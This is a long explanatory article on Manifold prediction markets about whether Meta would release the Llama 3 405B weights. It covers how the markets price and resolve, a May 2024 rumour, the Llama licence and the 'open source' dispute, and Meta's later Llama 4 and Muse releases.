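# Manifold markets on whether Meta would release the weights of Llama 3 405B

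## The unreleased model and how a Manifold question works

In the spring of 2024 Meta was training the largest of its Llama 3 language models and had not decided whether to let the public download it. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, wrote questions about what Meta would do, and other users bet on the answers. In late May a rumour spread that Meta would keep the model private. On 23 July Meta released it as Llama 3.1 405B, and the questions paid out to those who had bet on release. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists two released versions of the model: the raw "pre-trained" one and a "post-trained" one, trained further to make it a usable assistant.

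### What a company releases when it releases weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Palazzolo, in *The Problem with Meta's Llama 3 Launch; JD Vance Likes Open-Source*, describes them as the "settings" that determine how a model responds to questions. The "405B" in the name means there are 405 billion of them. At two bytes per number, a common format, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which is far too much for an ordinary home computer but manageable for a university or a firm that rents servers.

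A company can let people use a model without handing over this file. The user types into a website, or a program sends text through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software call another). The company's computers run the model and send back only the answer. In early 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only this way, ostensibly to control misuse, according to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A company that does this can refuse a request, close an account or change the model overnight.

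Someone who has downloaded the weights needs none of that. They can run the model on their own hardware and train it further for purposes the developer never had in mind. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. A model whose weights the public can download is usually called "open weights". Meta prefers "open source", which has a stricter meaning.

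### Meta's record up to April 2024

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers it approved case by case. The next month somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, as CyberScoop reported at the time. That summer Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had argued for this inside the company because language models would become basic infrastructure and so had to be open.

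On 18 April 2024 Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 and released two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A third, with more than 400 billion, was still in training. In *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model, today's generative AI landscape*, Goldman (2024) reported for Fortune that Meta would decide "whether and how" to release it after safety testing in the coming months. Her article carries a correction because she first reported that Meta had already decided to release the largest model as open source. The mistake was easy to make because Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 and, that same day, those of the two smaller Llama 3 models.

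Meta might have treated the largest model differently from the two smaller ones. Ragavan Srinivasan, the Meta vice-president in charge of Llama, told Goldman that it was "trending to be on par" with some of the best proprietary models. The smaller two were not at that level. Releasing the largest model would mean giving away something competitors charged for. Goldman describes Meta's strategy as an attempt to control the platform on which others build and find a way to earn money from it later. In April 2024, traders could therefore see that Meta's track record pointed towards release, but the company's statement had not promised it.

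### What a trader buys

Anyone with an account can write a question on Manifold. The writer chooses the wording, sets the date trading stops, and should add resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the question resolves YES or NO. Other users then buy shares with mana (Ṁ), the site's play currency. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. A NO share does the reverse.

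The site displays the price of a YES share as a probability. If YES is at 50% and a trader believes the true chance is 60%, each share costs Ṁ0.50 and is worth Ṁ0.60 to them on average, so they have a reason to buy. Their buying raises the price, and they have no reason to buy more once it reaches 60%. Traders can also sell at the current price before the market closes, so someone who expects a rumour to frighten other people can profit from it without believing it.

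The person who wrote the question normally resolves it too, so a lot depends on how that person reads a word such as "release". Creators may use their own judgement, and Manifold's moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. A creator can also choose a percentage instead of YES or NO, in which case each share pays the corresponding fraction. A resolution of N/A cancels the question and reverses the trades. Creators could once choose N/A themselves, but today only moderators and staff can. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists a ban on N/A resolutions among the rule changes that Manifold was planning that May.

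### What mana was worth in 2024

Mana was play money that users could buy at Ṁ100 per dollar until the end of April 2024, and they could have Manifold donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. On 1 May the rate changed to Ṁ1,000 per dollar. A week earlier, Thunberg (2024) had urged users in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* to donate their balances while they were still worth ten times as much to charities.

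Manifold said that it was not working as a business and wanted to offer cash prizes, which would turn mana into a liability it had to be able to pay. One of its co-founders, replying under Thunberg's post, said that the outstanding mana was worth roughly $1.2 million and that the company had $1.5 million in the bank. He added that he thought the rate change was a terrible solution. Manifold's *Why pivot* denied that this was a devaluation, on the grounds that users could still donate in full before the change and nobody would end up financially worse off. That holds for people who acted in time. Traders had little of their own money at stake. According to the same document, users had bought about $130,000 worth of mana in the site's whole history, while Manifold was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, most of it from a grant.

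Manifold changed other rules along with the rate. *Manifold exploring real cash prizes* quotes the announcement, which included an end to loans against open bets after 30 April, a ban on transfers between users and a substantially higher charge for creating a question. By the time of the rumour about Llama, mana cost a tenth of what it had cost a month before. Manifold had also stopped adding up to Ṁ20 to a question's funds for each new trader, so new questions no longer grew deeper automatically as people joined them. Manifold later told its investors that it had shut down the cash prizes and gone back to play money.

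### How the price forms

On a question with few traders, a buyer may find nobody who wants to sell. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a program that will always trade, at a price it calculates from a pool of YES and NO shares. The question creator's fee funds the initial pool.

Suppose a trader spends Ṁ10 on YES. The program turns the Ṁ10 into 10 YES shares and 10 NO shares, which is safe because one of each always pays exactly Ṁ1 between them, whatever happens. All of them go into the pool. The program then takes YES shares out and gives them to the trader until the pool again satisfies a fixed rule. With y YES shares and n NO shares in the pool, the rule is that

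y^p × n^(1−p) stays constant,

and the probability on display is

p × n / (p × n + (1 − p) × y).

Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes the first formula in words, as a weighted geometric mean whose weights come from the probability the creator chose at the start. Manifold (2022), a draft for an extension of the system, writes out both formulas for a pool with equal numbers of each share. The number p is there for convenience. When the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares, the second formula gives exactly p, so a creator who thinks an event is 70% likely can open the question at 70% with no shares left over.

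When p = 0.5, y × n stays constant and the probability is n / (y + n). *Designing prediction markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the constant product follows from this probability formula, provided each tiny fraction of a share costs the current price. If a trader spends a tiny amount b on YES, the NO side of the pool grows by b. The YES side also gains b but loses the b × (y + n) / n shares that the trader buys, so it shrinks by b × y / n overall. Relative to their sizes, the NO side grows by b / n and the YES side shrinks by b / n, so their product stays constant.

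Docs.rs' *prediction_market* repeats a small example from Manifold's documentation. The pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 40%. A trader spends Ṁ1 on YES, which brings the pool to 4 YES and 3 NO, a product of 12. The program then removes 2 YES shares to return the product to 6 and gives them to the trader. The price is now 60%.

### One bet on a thin question

An invented question on whether Meta will release the weights has p = 0.5 and no fees. Its pool holds 140 YES shares and 860 NO shares, so the price is 86%. A trader hears that Meta has changed its mind, estimates a 60% chance of release, and buys NO shares until the price falls to 60%.

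| Step | YES in pool | NO in pool | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 860 | 86% |
| Trader spends Ṁ143.3 on NO and receives 578.3 NO shares | 283.3 | 425.0 | 60% |
| Another trader spends Ṁ435.0 on YES and receives 578.3 YES shares | 140 | 860 | 86% |

The product is 120,400 throughout, apart from rounding. The first trader pays an average of about Ṁ0.25 per NO share, as the price rises from Ṁ0.14 to Ṁ0.40 during the trade. The trader collects Ṁ578 if Meta keeps the weights private and loses Ṁ143 if Meta releases them. At the rate in force from 1 May 2024, Ṁ143 was worth about 14 cents.

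So one person can move the displayed probability by 26 points with a small stake, and it stays there unless someone moves it back. As the third row of the table shows, a second trader who still believes in 86% must stake Ṁ435 to do that, three times the first trader's stake, and makes Ṁ143 if Meta releases the weights. By their own estimate, the second trader's expected profit is about Ṁ62, but they have to notice the question and have the mana free.

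The price reflects how much people can spend as well as what they think. If the first trader had held only Ṁ50, the price would have stopped at about 77%, even with the same opinion.

The cost of moving the price is proportional to the size of the pool. If both sides of the invented pool were ten times larger, the same move would cost Ṁ1,433. The invented pool results when a question opens at 50% with about Ṁ347 in it and traders then push it up to 86%. The old bonus added Ṁ20 per trader for up to 100 traders, so a popular question could gain Ṁ2,000 on top of what its creator paid, enough to make it several times harder to move.

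Past trading does not by itself make a market more liquid. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* describes a question on which people have already traded Ṁ100,000. Those bets matched YES buyers with NO buyers, who keep their shares, and a new order can only be matched with someone willing to trade now. Limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a stated price, can provide the other side of that trade. Manifold fills a bet from them before it uses the pool. A standing offer of Ṁ880 for YES at 86% would have filled the whole NO bet in the example without moving the price.

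Real questions about Llama 3 could attract less trading than the invented one. In Manifold's *How many active parameters will the largest Llama 3 have*, a user who had not worked out how to set up a numerical question used a formula to convert the model's size into a percentage. The page shows a price of 77% next to a count of 6 and a sum of Ṁ102, which indicate that hardly anyone traded on the question. On the user's scale, 77% stands for about 335 billion parameters, and the actual 405 billion comes to 80%. A trader would have earned almost nothing by correcting a three-point difference in such a small market.

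## What the price showed before the release

On 22 May 2024 Jimmy Apples, a pseudonymous X account known for leaks about AI companies, posted that Meta would not open the weights of its largest Llama 3 model. The next day Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #65*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that a Manifold question on whether Meta would release them was still at 86% for release. Traders who kept their YES shares won, but it is harder to tell whether they had good reason to ignore the rumour, partly because Mowshowitz's figure is the only recorded price.

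### One recorded price

Mowshowitz gives the market's price but not the question's exact wording, creator, opening date, deadline, number of traders or volume. He calls it the market "I found", so there may have been others. He also writes that it "continues to trade" at 86%, which implies a similar price before the rumour. That single figure doesn't show what traders thought in April, when Meta announced the model, or what they did in July, when Palazzolo told readers of The Information to expect the release on the 23rd. By then, a buyer of YES shares faced little risk beyond a delay or a dispute over the wording.

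Few people may have been trading, judging by similar questions. Manifold's *Which (if any) "big tech" companies will "open source" their AI models in 2024?* shows 38 and Ṁ3,206, apparently the number of traders and the mana they bet, spread over 19 options. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* shows 22 and Ṁ1,035, about a dollar's worth at the rate in force from May. In July, Mowshowitz's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* described the volume on a related question about the model as tiny. The question at 86% may have been busier.

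None of them can replace the missing prices, because they were about different events. For example, one option on the big-tech question was that Meta would open the "successor" to Llama 2 under a restricted licence. Opening the two smaller Llama 3 models could satisfy that option, even if Meta didn't open the 405B.

### What Zuckerberg had promised

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had spoken favorably of openness for months without committing to it. In September 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hoped to make the next Llama open once Meta had a process for testing its safety, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's Llama 3 400 Bn Might Not be Open Source*. Early in 2024 he said in a video that Meta was training Llama 3 and would make it open source. A user linked to the video under the big-tech question on Manifold.

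Zuckerberg set out his conditions most fully in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, released as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg* on 18 April, the day Meta released the smaller models. He said he was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would keep a model closed if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that opening it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg would not name one and said the test was whether Meta could mitigate the harmful behaviour it found.

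That left him a lot of what Fortune (2025) later called "wiggle room". But a careful trader could still infer from the interview that he was unlikely to decide the 405B, which was then in training, was too dangerous to publish. When Patel asked for written thresholds, Zuckerberg conceded the point about extreme risks but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. He guessed that those would remain the practical problem for the next generation of models, and maybe the one after.

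Zuckerberg also set a commercial condition. When Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion, he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He expected Meta to save billions of dollars if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply. Publishing its server designs had already saved Meta money, because suppliers standardised on them and prices fell. He also resented Apple and Google's power to block features in Meta's phone apps, and did not want a few AI companies to gain the same power over him. He said the decision would be "trickier" if the model itself became the product, but he did not think Meta was in that position.

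He said only that Meta would "hopefully" get to roll out the 405B later in the year, which could have meant a launch inside Meta's own apps. But elsewhere in the interview he talked about what other people would be able to build on top of it, and that makes sense only if they have the weights.

### Reasons to expect a refusal

The economic case for NO came from the investor John Luttig, who argued that spring that the most capable models would end up closed. Each generation costs far more to train than the last. A company that gives its weights away bears that cost but cannot charge everyone who uses the model, so at some point it must either close its models or stop competing with the most capable ones. Luttig also thought that free models saved users less money than they appeared to, since users have to host and maintain them and may need more computing power to get the same quality. He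 accepted that people who valued local control would still use smaller open models.

Luttig's argument relied partly on a weak general claim that free software is worse than paid software. Linux, which runs much of the world's server hardware, is an obvious counterexample. His main point about cost is better, and people inside Meta had worried about something similar. Fortune (2024) describes an argument among executives over Llama 2. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's research laboratory, wanted a wide release because it would improve the model faster and more cheaply. One objection was about what would happen once customers got used to a free product.

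Luttig's argument, however, gave no date, which limited its use as a reason to bet against the 405B. Meta earned its money from advertising and could afford to give away a model for longer than a company that sold access to one. When the 405B came out, it ranked second among the 67 models that Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* tracked at the time, so Meta did give away a model close to the best available. A trader who bought NO shares in May 2024 because of Luttig's essay would have been about two years early. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026, according to *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (2026), and in September it published those of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Willison (2026) welcomed as Meta's return to open weights. This combination of a closed flagship and a small open model is roughly what Luttig described.

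Safety and regulation were the other reasons to buy NO. Meta had not finished testing the model, and the California legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would put safety duties on developers of the largest models.

### The rumour and the reply

Jimmy Apples blamed Meta's supposed decision on SB 1047 and on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had left long before and become a major funder of AI safety work. Apples offered no evidence, and Mowshowitz could not find an independent source. Someone then asked LeCun on X whether the story was scaremongering or Meta had changed its stance on open source. LeCun answered, "Patience my blue friend. It's still being tuned."

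LeCun's reply recommending patience counted slightly in favour of YES, though it answered neither half of the question. He could have written it whether Meta had settled on release or was still undecided. If Meta had decided against release, he might have preferred to say nothing, since people do not usually recommend patience to someone waiting for something that will never come.

Analytics India Magazine and Mowshowitz drew opposite conclusions from the same exchange. The magazine opened its article by announcing that the predictions were coming true and that Meta would most likely keep the model closed. The article cited no source beyond the post, so a trader who read both had still seen only one piece of evidence. Mowshowitz took the steady price as a reason to dismiss the story. He assumed the story was a disingenuous attempt to discredit SB 1047 and effective altruism, the philanthropic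 movement that Moskovitz supports.

The timing fits his suspicion. The same issue of his newsletter reports that SB 1047 had just passed the California Senate, and a story that the bill had already deprived developers of a free model would have hurt the bill. The stated causes were also weak, because the bill had passed only one chamber and did not yet bind anyone, and Moskovitz had no say in what Meta released.

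### How far the price should have fallen

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, and is easiest to use with odds. A price of 86% means odds of 86 to 14, or about 6.1 to 1, in favour of release. To update, a trader estimates how many times more likely the post would be if Meta were going to withhold the weights than if it were going to release them, and divides the odds by that number. If the number is three, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, or a price of 67%.

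| How many times likelier the post was if Meta would not release | Price after the post |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 38% |

The price stays at 86% only if the ratio is almost exactly 1, meaning that Jimmy Apples was just as likely to post the story whether or not it was true. That is hard to believe of an account that people followed for its leaks. If Meta had decided to keep the model closed, many employees would have known, and one of them might well have told him. A political motive makes a false post more likely, which lowers the ratio, but not all the way to 1. A ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems fair, though this is a judgement and nobody has measured how often the account was right.

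The calculation in the table makes the price look worse than it should, because it treats every outcome other than YES as a refusal by Meta. A question like this can also resolve NO if Meta releases the weights after the deadline, or if the question's creator decides that what Meta released does not match the wording. Zuckerberg had spoken only of "later in the year", and a question with a deadline of 30 June would have resolved NO even though Meta released the weights in July.

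A question's wording was a real risk for Manifold traders. In the comments on *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, traders argued over whether any Llama model could qualify, since the criteria demanded a public codebase. Leaks also complicate such questions, because they let the public download weights that the company never meant to publish. One Manifold question asked whether users should expect Meta's language-model research to stay open through 2024, and its creator specified in advance that leaked weights could count as proof of openness if the licence allowed research use. Such doubts can hold a price down even after the event. Manifold's *Will a flagship (>60T training bytes) open-weights LLM from Meta* was written after the 405B was out, yet the list of related questions beside it still shows the question about an open Meta model beating GPT-4 at 67%. Traders there may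 have doubted the benchmark results as well as the term "open source".

Suppose, for illustration, that the missing 14 points consisted of 8 for refusal, 4 for delay and 2 for disputed wording. The rumour was about refusal, so only the 8 should grow. If the post was three times as likely under refusal as under any other outcome, the 8 becomes 24 and the total becomes 86 + 24 + 4 + 2 = 116. The probability of YES is then 86/116, or 74%. If the post was only 1.5 times as likely under refusal, the probability is 83%.

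Jimmy Apples wrote about what Meta intended in May, but traders were betting on what it would eventually do. Because plans can change, even a true leak would have left some chance of release, which is another reason for a smaller drop. LeCun's reply should have reduced the drop a little further. A fall of 3 to 12 points would have been defensible, so traders who did nothing made at most a small mistake.

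### Whether anyone was ignoring it

This assumes that traders had seen the rumour and considered it. Mowshowitz checked the price about a day after the post, and a market with little trading may go a day without a bet.

Traders also had little reason to hurry. In the invented pool of 140 YES and 860 NO shares from the previous section, a trader who thought the right price was 74% would have spent about Ṁ65 on NO shares to bring it there. By their own estimate, the expected profit was about Ṁ22, or roughly two cents. Someone trading for the money would not have bothered, though someone who enjoyed being right might have.

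This weakens Mowshowitz's use of the price as a reason to doubt the post. An 86% price would have been a good reason if dozens of well-informed people had read the post and kept buying at that price. But the price would also have been 86% if nobody had traded since the post, and then it would have reflected only what people thought beforehand. Mowshowitz does not give the trading volume for 22 and 23 May, which would distinguish the two cases. His other reasons for doubting the story, above all the lack of any evidence or second source, did not depend on the market.

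### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, and lower scores are better. Meta released the weights, so a forecast of 86% scores (0.86 − 1)² = 0.0196, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If Meta had not released them, the 86% forecast would have scored 0.74.

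| Forecast | Score given the release | Score had the question resolved NO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 86% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Because Meta released the weights, the traders who left the price at 86% scored better than anyone who had cut their estimate to 67% or 74% because of the rumour. But a forecaster who had said 99% in May, when the model was unfinished and Meta had not committed to releasing it, would have scored better than all of them. On a single question, the best score always goes to whoever was most confident in the correct outcome, even if they had no grounds for it.

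The Brier score rewards honesty only on average. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction makes it worse. A forecaster who rightly believes 86% should expect a score of 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.12. The 0.02 on this question is better than that because the likelier outcome happened.

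A forecaster is well calibrated if about 86% of the events they call 86% likely happen. One question cannot test this, because either outcome is possible at 86%. The release was about 1.3 times as probable if the true chance was 86% as if it was 67%, so it is only weak evidence for the higher figure.

More questions would help, but distinguishing a true rate of 86% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence takes well over a hundred independent questions. Even if 100 of them were all correctly priced at 86%, chance would typically move the share resolving YES three or four points away from 86%. Other Manifold questions about Llama 3 would add little to the count, because many of them depended on the same decision by Meta.

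## The release, the resolution and the later questions

On 23 July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on its own download site and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This settled any question that was only about whether Meta would release the weights. Questions that used the words "open source" were harder to settle, and Manifold users argued about some of them for months.

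### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced the 405B, new versions of the 8B and 70B models, and a compressed copy of the 405B that stores each number in one byte instead of two. The compression halves the size of the weights to about 405 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single server. Meta had trained the 405B on over 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) with more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and releasing the weights did not give others the means to repeat that training.

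Meta did not release the training data or the versions that handle images, video and speech, which were still under development according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a critic lists other things Meta would have to publish, including the training code and the code that prepared the data. A Manifold trader, however, wrote that Meta had published its training code. The two may have meant different things by this, since Meta's licence covers "training-enabling code", which could be enough to train the finished model further but not to build it from scratch.

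### The licence

Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge. The main exception is that companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024 need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. The count includes affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the limit by using a small subsidiary. Because the date is fixed, a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights. The clause affects only a handful of companies, including Meta's main rivals.

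Everyone else must follow an acceptable use policy. Much of it bans things that are already illegal, such as fraud and human trafficking, but it also bans some lawful work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company that used the model to help run the grid would therefore break the policy.

*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the Llama 3.1 licence with the one for the smaller models that Meta had released in April. The April licence forbade people to use Llama or its output to improve any other large language model, and Meta dropped this ban in July. A developer could now have the 405B write thousands of worked answers and train a smaller model on them, a method called distillation. If the developer publishes the smaller model, its name must begin with "Llama". For many firms this permission was probably worth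 more than the 405B itself, which Meta admitted the average developer would find challenging to use.

Anyone who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model, though Meta could enforce this only in court.

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, had already objected to Meta's use of the term for Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which cites points 5 and 6 of the definition. The 700 million limit breaks point 5, which bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, and the ban on military and infrastructure work breaks point 6, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavour.

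The organisation repeated the objection for Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and added that the licence denies users "freedom 0", the freedom to use the model for any purpose. It also objected that newer Llama licences exclude people in the European Union, but this does not apply to the 405B, because the Llama 3.1 licence has no such clause. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum traced an exclusion of Europeans to a passage in the Llama 4 licence on models that handle more than text.

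The Open Source Initiative argues that Llama's licence already fails its older definition of open source, so its newer definition for AI systems isn't needed to judge Llama. Releasing the missing training data and code would not have changed that conclusion.

Most people can do nearly everything with the 405B that they could do with open-source software. But companies expect to be able to use a product labelled "open source" without checking whether their line of business is allowed, and with Llama they do have to check. "Open weights" would have described the release accurately. Willison (2026), in *46 posts tagged "meta"*, mentions a theory that Meta insisted on "open source" because the EU's AI Act has special rules for open-source models and does not require them to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

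### Four wordings for one release

Whether the July release counts as a YES depends on what the question's creator wrote.

| Wording | Result for the 405B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public can download the weights | YES | Meta posted them on 23 July |
| "Open source", with restrictions like Llama 2's | YES | People can download and retrain the model, but the largest companies need permission |
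| "Open source", with no restriction on who can use it | NO | The largest companies need permission |
| Released under an MIT, Apache or GPL licence | NO | Meta wrote its own licence |

MIT, Apache and GPL are standard licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

On Metaculus, another forecasting site, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be "widely available for download" before 2025. The licence didn't matter under this wording, but somebody still had to judge how capable the model was. The question drew 107 forecasters, stood at 99% at the end and resolved YES.

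The Manifold user VictorsOtherVector wrote a question about which big technology companies would open their models in 2024. He put "open source" in quotation marks because of the 700 million limit, and gave each company one answer for a release with restrictions and another for a release without them. The restricted answer for Llama 2's successor had resolved YES by September 2024. One trader bet Ṁ500 that the unrestricted answer would also resolve YES, arguing that the 3.1 licence was looser than Llama 2's. Another user quoted the 700 million clause in reply, and Manifold later showed the unrestricted answer at 5%.

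VictorsOtherVector used "without restrictions" to refer only to who could use a model. The matching answer for Google resolved YES after Google released Gemma, even though its terms allowed only "responsible" commercial use. The 405B therefore failed only because of the 700 million clause, not because of its use policy. He said that he worked for Google and had known in advance that Gemma would be fairly open. He had promised at the start not to bet on the question.

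### When the creator left the term undefined

Two other Manifold questions were about whether an open-source model would beat GPT-4 by the end of 2024. Traders on both argued about the 405B, and the two questions resolved differently.

The smaller question covered only Meta's models. It required a higher average score than GPT-4's on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC (school science).

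| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | not reported |
| MMLU | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| ARC | 96.3% | 96.9% |

Meta had not reported a HellaSwag score, probably because some of the test's questions might have been in the training data. The creator left that benchmark out, noted that the 405B also ranked higher than GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' votes, and resolved the question YES on 3 January 2025. The resolution was reasonable, because the 405B needed only 92.5% on HellaSwag to match GPT-4's total, nearly three points less than GPT-4 had scored on that test. GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0 and the 405B's two to 185.5. The comparison slightly favours the 405B, because GPT-4's MMLU prompts included a few worked examples, while the 405B's had none but let it reason step by step before answering.

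The creator acknowledged that people disagreed about whether the model was open source but decided to count it. When a Manifold user objected that it was "just open weights", the reply was that it depended on whom you asked.

The larger question had 73 traders and a volume of about Ṁ24,000, and resolved N/A. Its creator had promised to specify later how many benchmarks a model must win, but never did. Traders also disagreed about what the requirement for a public codebase meant for a language model. The creator had apparently stopped answering, so they had to guess how the moderators would interpret it. One trader bought Ṁ250 of NO after deciding that the 405B did not qualify, and another placed a standing order for Ṁ2,000 of NO. The N/A resolution reversed all the trades, so the traders earned nothing from them.

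Defining the terms in advance would have prevented most of this. The creator of Manifold's *Will FAIR's research on LLMs still be open through 2024?* specified beforehand that weights released under a research licence would count as open, with or without code. That question resolved YES on 1 January 2025, and the only comment on it is "Llama 3".

After the weights were released, traders also bet on how good the model was. Mowshowitz found one market that gave the 405B a 29% chance of reaching first place on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and another that gave it a 74% chance of beating the version of GPT-4 Turbo in fifth place. Together, the prices imply a 45% chance that it would beat that version without reaching first place. Mowshowitz thought this was too high because only 30 rating points separated the two positions.

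### The open-source licence in the Llama 4 question

Nathan Young's Manifold question *Will SB 1047 become law?* also asked whether Meta would open-source Llama 4 "or equivalent". His criteria required the full weights and "an open-source license (e.g., MIT, Apache, GPL)". By November 2025, Meta had released two Llama 4 models, and California's governor had vetoed the bill more than a year earlier. The market showed a 93% chance that the bill fails and Llama 4 is open source, and a 6% chance that the bill fails and Llama 4 is not open source. These probabilities imply a 94% chance that Llama 4 counts as open source if the bill fails.

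A literal reading of the criteria leads to the opposite answer. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same 700 million clause as its predecessor and is not one of the licences Young named. Yet the traders who commented argued only about which model counted as the successor to Llama 3. Some thought it was Maverick, which Meta had released, and others thought it was Behemoth, a larger model that Meta had only previewed.

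The market had only 17 traders, but its small size does not fully explain the price. Anyone who saw even a one-in-four chance that Young would apply his own criteria should have bought the 6% answer. Perhaps the traders expected him to follow everyday usage, as the creator of the smaller GPT-4 question had done. They may also have bet on the headline without reading as far as the licence.

The question runs until 2029 and has since become harder to resolve. Young also allowed for a successor to Llama 3 under another name, and in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under an Apache licence. If Young accepts Glimmer as a successor, his conditions for YES are met. But he wrote that the answer is NO if Meta releases Llama 4 without an open-source licence, as it did in April 2025.

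### Behemoth and Llama 5

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, on 5 April 2025. The same day it previewed Behemoth, which was still in training and had 2 trillion parameters according to one trader. Meta had also previewed the 405B during training a year earlier, but it did not go on to release Behemoth's weights as it had the 405B's. Willison described the model that Meta launched in April 2026 as its first since Llama 4, and he mentions no release of Behemoth in his posts on the company up to November 2026.

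Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* (2025) has unusually careful criteria. Its creator lists the official channels that count, accepts a renamed model, and excludes leaks and API access. In December 2025 traders put 62% on a date after 1 September 2026 and split the rest among three earlier periods. But the market has no answer for "never", so traders who thought Meta had abandoned Behemoth could express that only by betting on the last period. The 62% therefore cannot be read as the chance of a late release. Only four people had traded, for a total of Ṁ125.

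On a later Manifold market, *When will Meta release Llama 5?* (2025), a user asked in August 2025 whether a successor with a different name would count. The creator replied that the name had to include "Llama 5" or a close variant. In December traders gave a 38% chance of release before July 2026 and 49% before January 2027. Meta then called its new models Muse. The July date passed without a Llama 5, and the January date is a few weeks away. Anyone who correctly forecast that Meta would launch a major new model by the summer, and bought YES, lost because of the model's name.

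### The Muse models

On 6 April 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta was about to release its first models developed under Alexandr Wang, who had joined the year before. Meta planned to offer open-source versions eventually, but Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. Meta's actions over the next six months were consistent with both parts of the report.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | What the public got |
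|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Use through Meta's website and app |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Use through Meta's paid services |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Weights, under Meta's own licence |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered outside developers only a private API preview for selected users. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and reported that Meta hoped to open later versions.

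Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) confirms the Apache licence, so Glimmer passes the licence test in all four wordings, which the 405B did not. The same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Publication took more than nine weeks, so a trader who relied on the promise and bet on the end of September would have lost.

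Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, twice as many as the 405B, that uses 42 billion of them at a time. An open model this large fits Luttig's forecast less well than Glimmer does. But unlike the 405B, Spark Open was not Meta's best model when it came out. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and launched Wonder, its most capable model, three days before Spark Open. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Wonder is available only through the company's API and coding tool, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep it proprietary.

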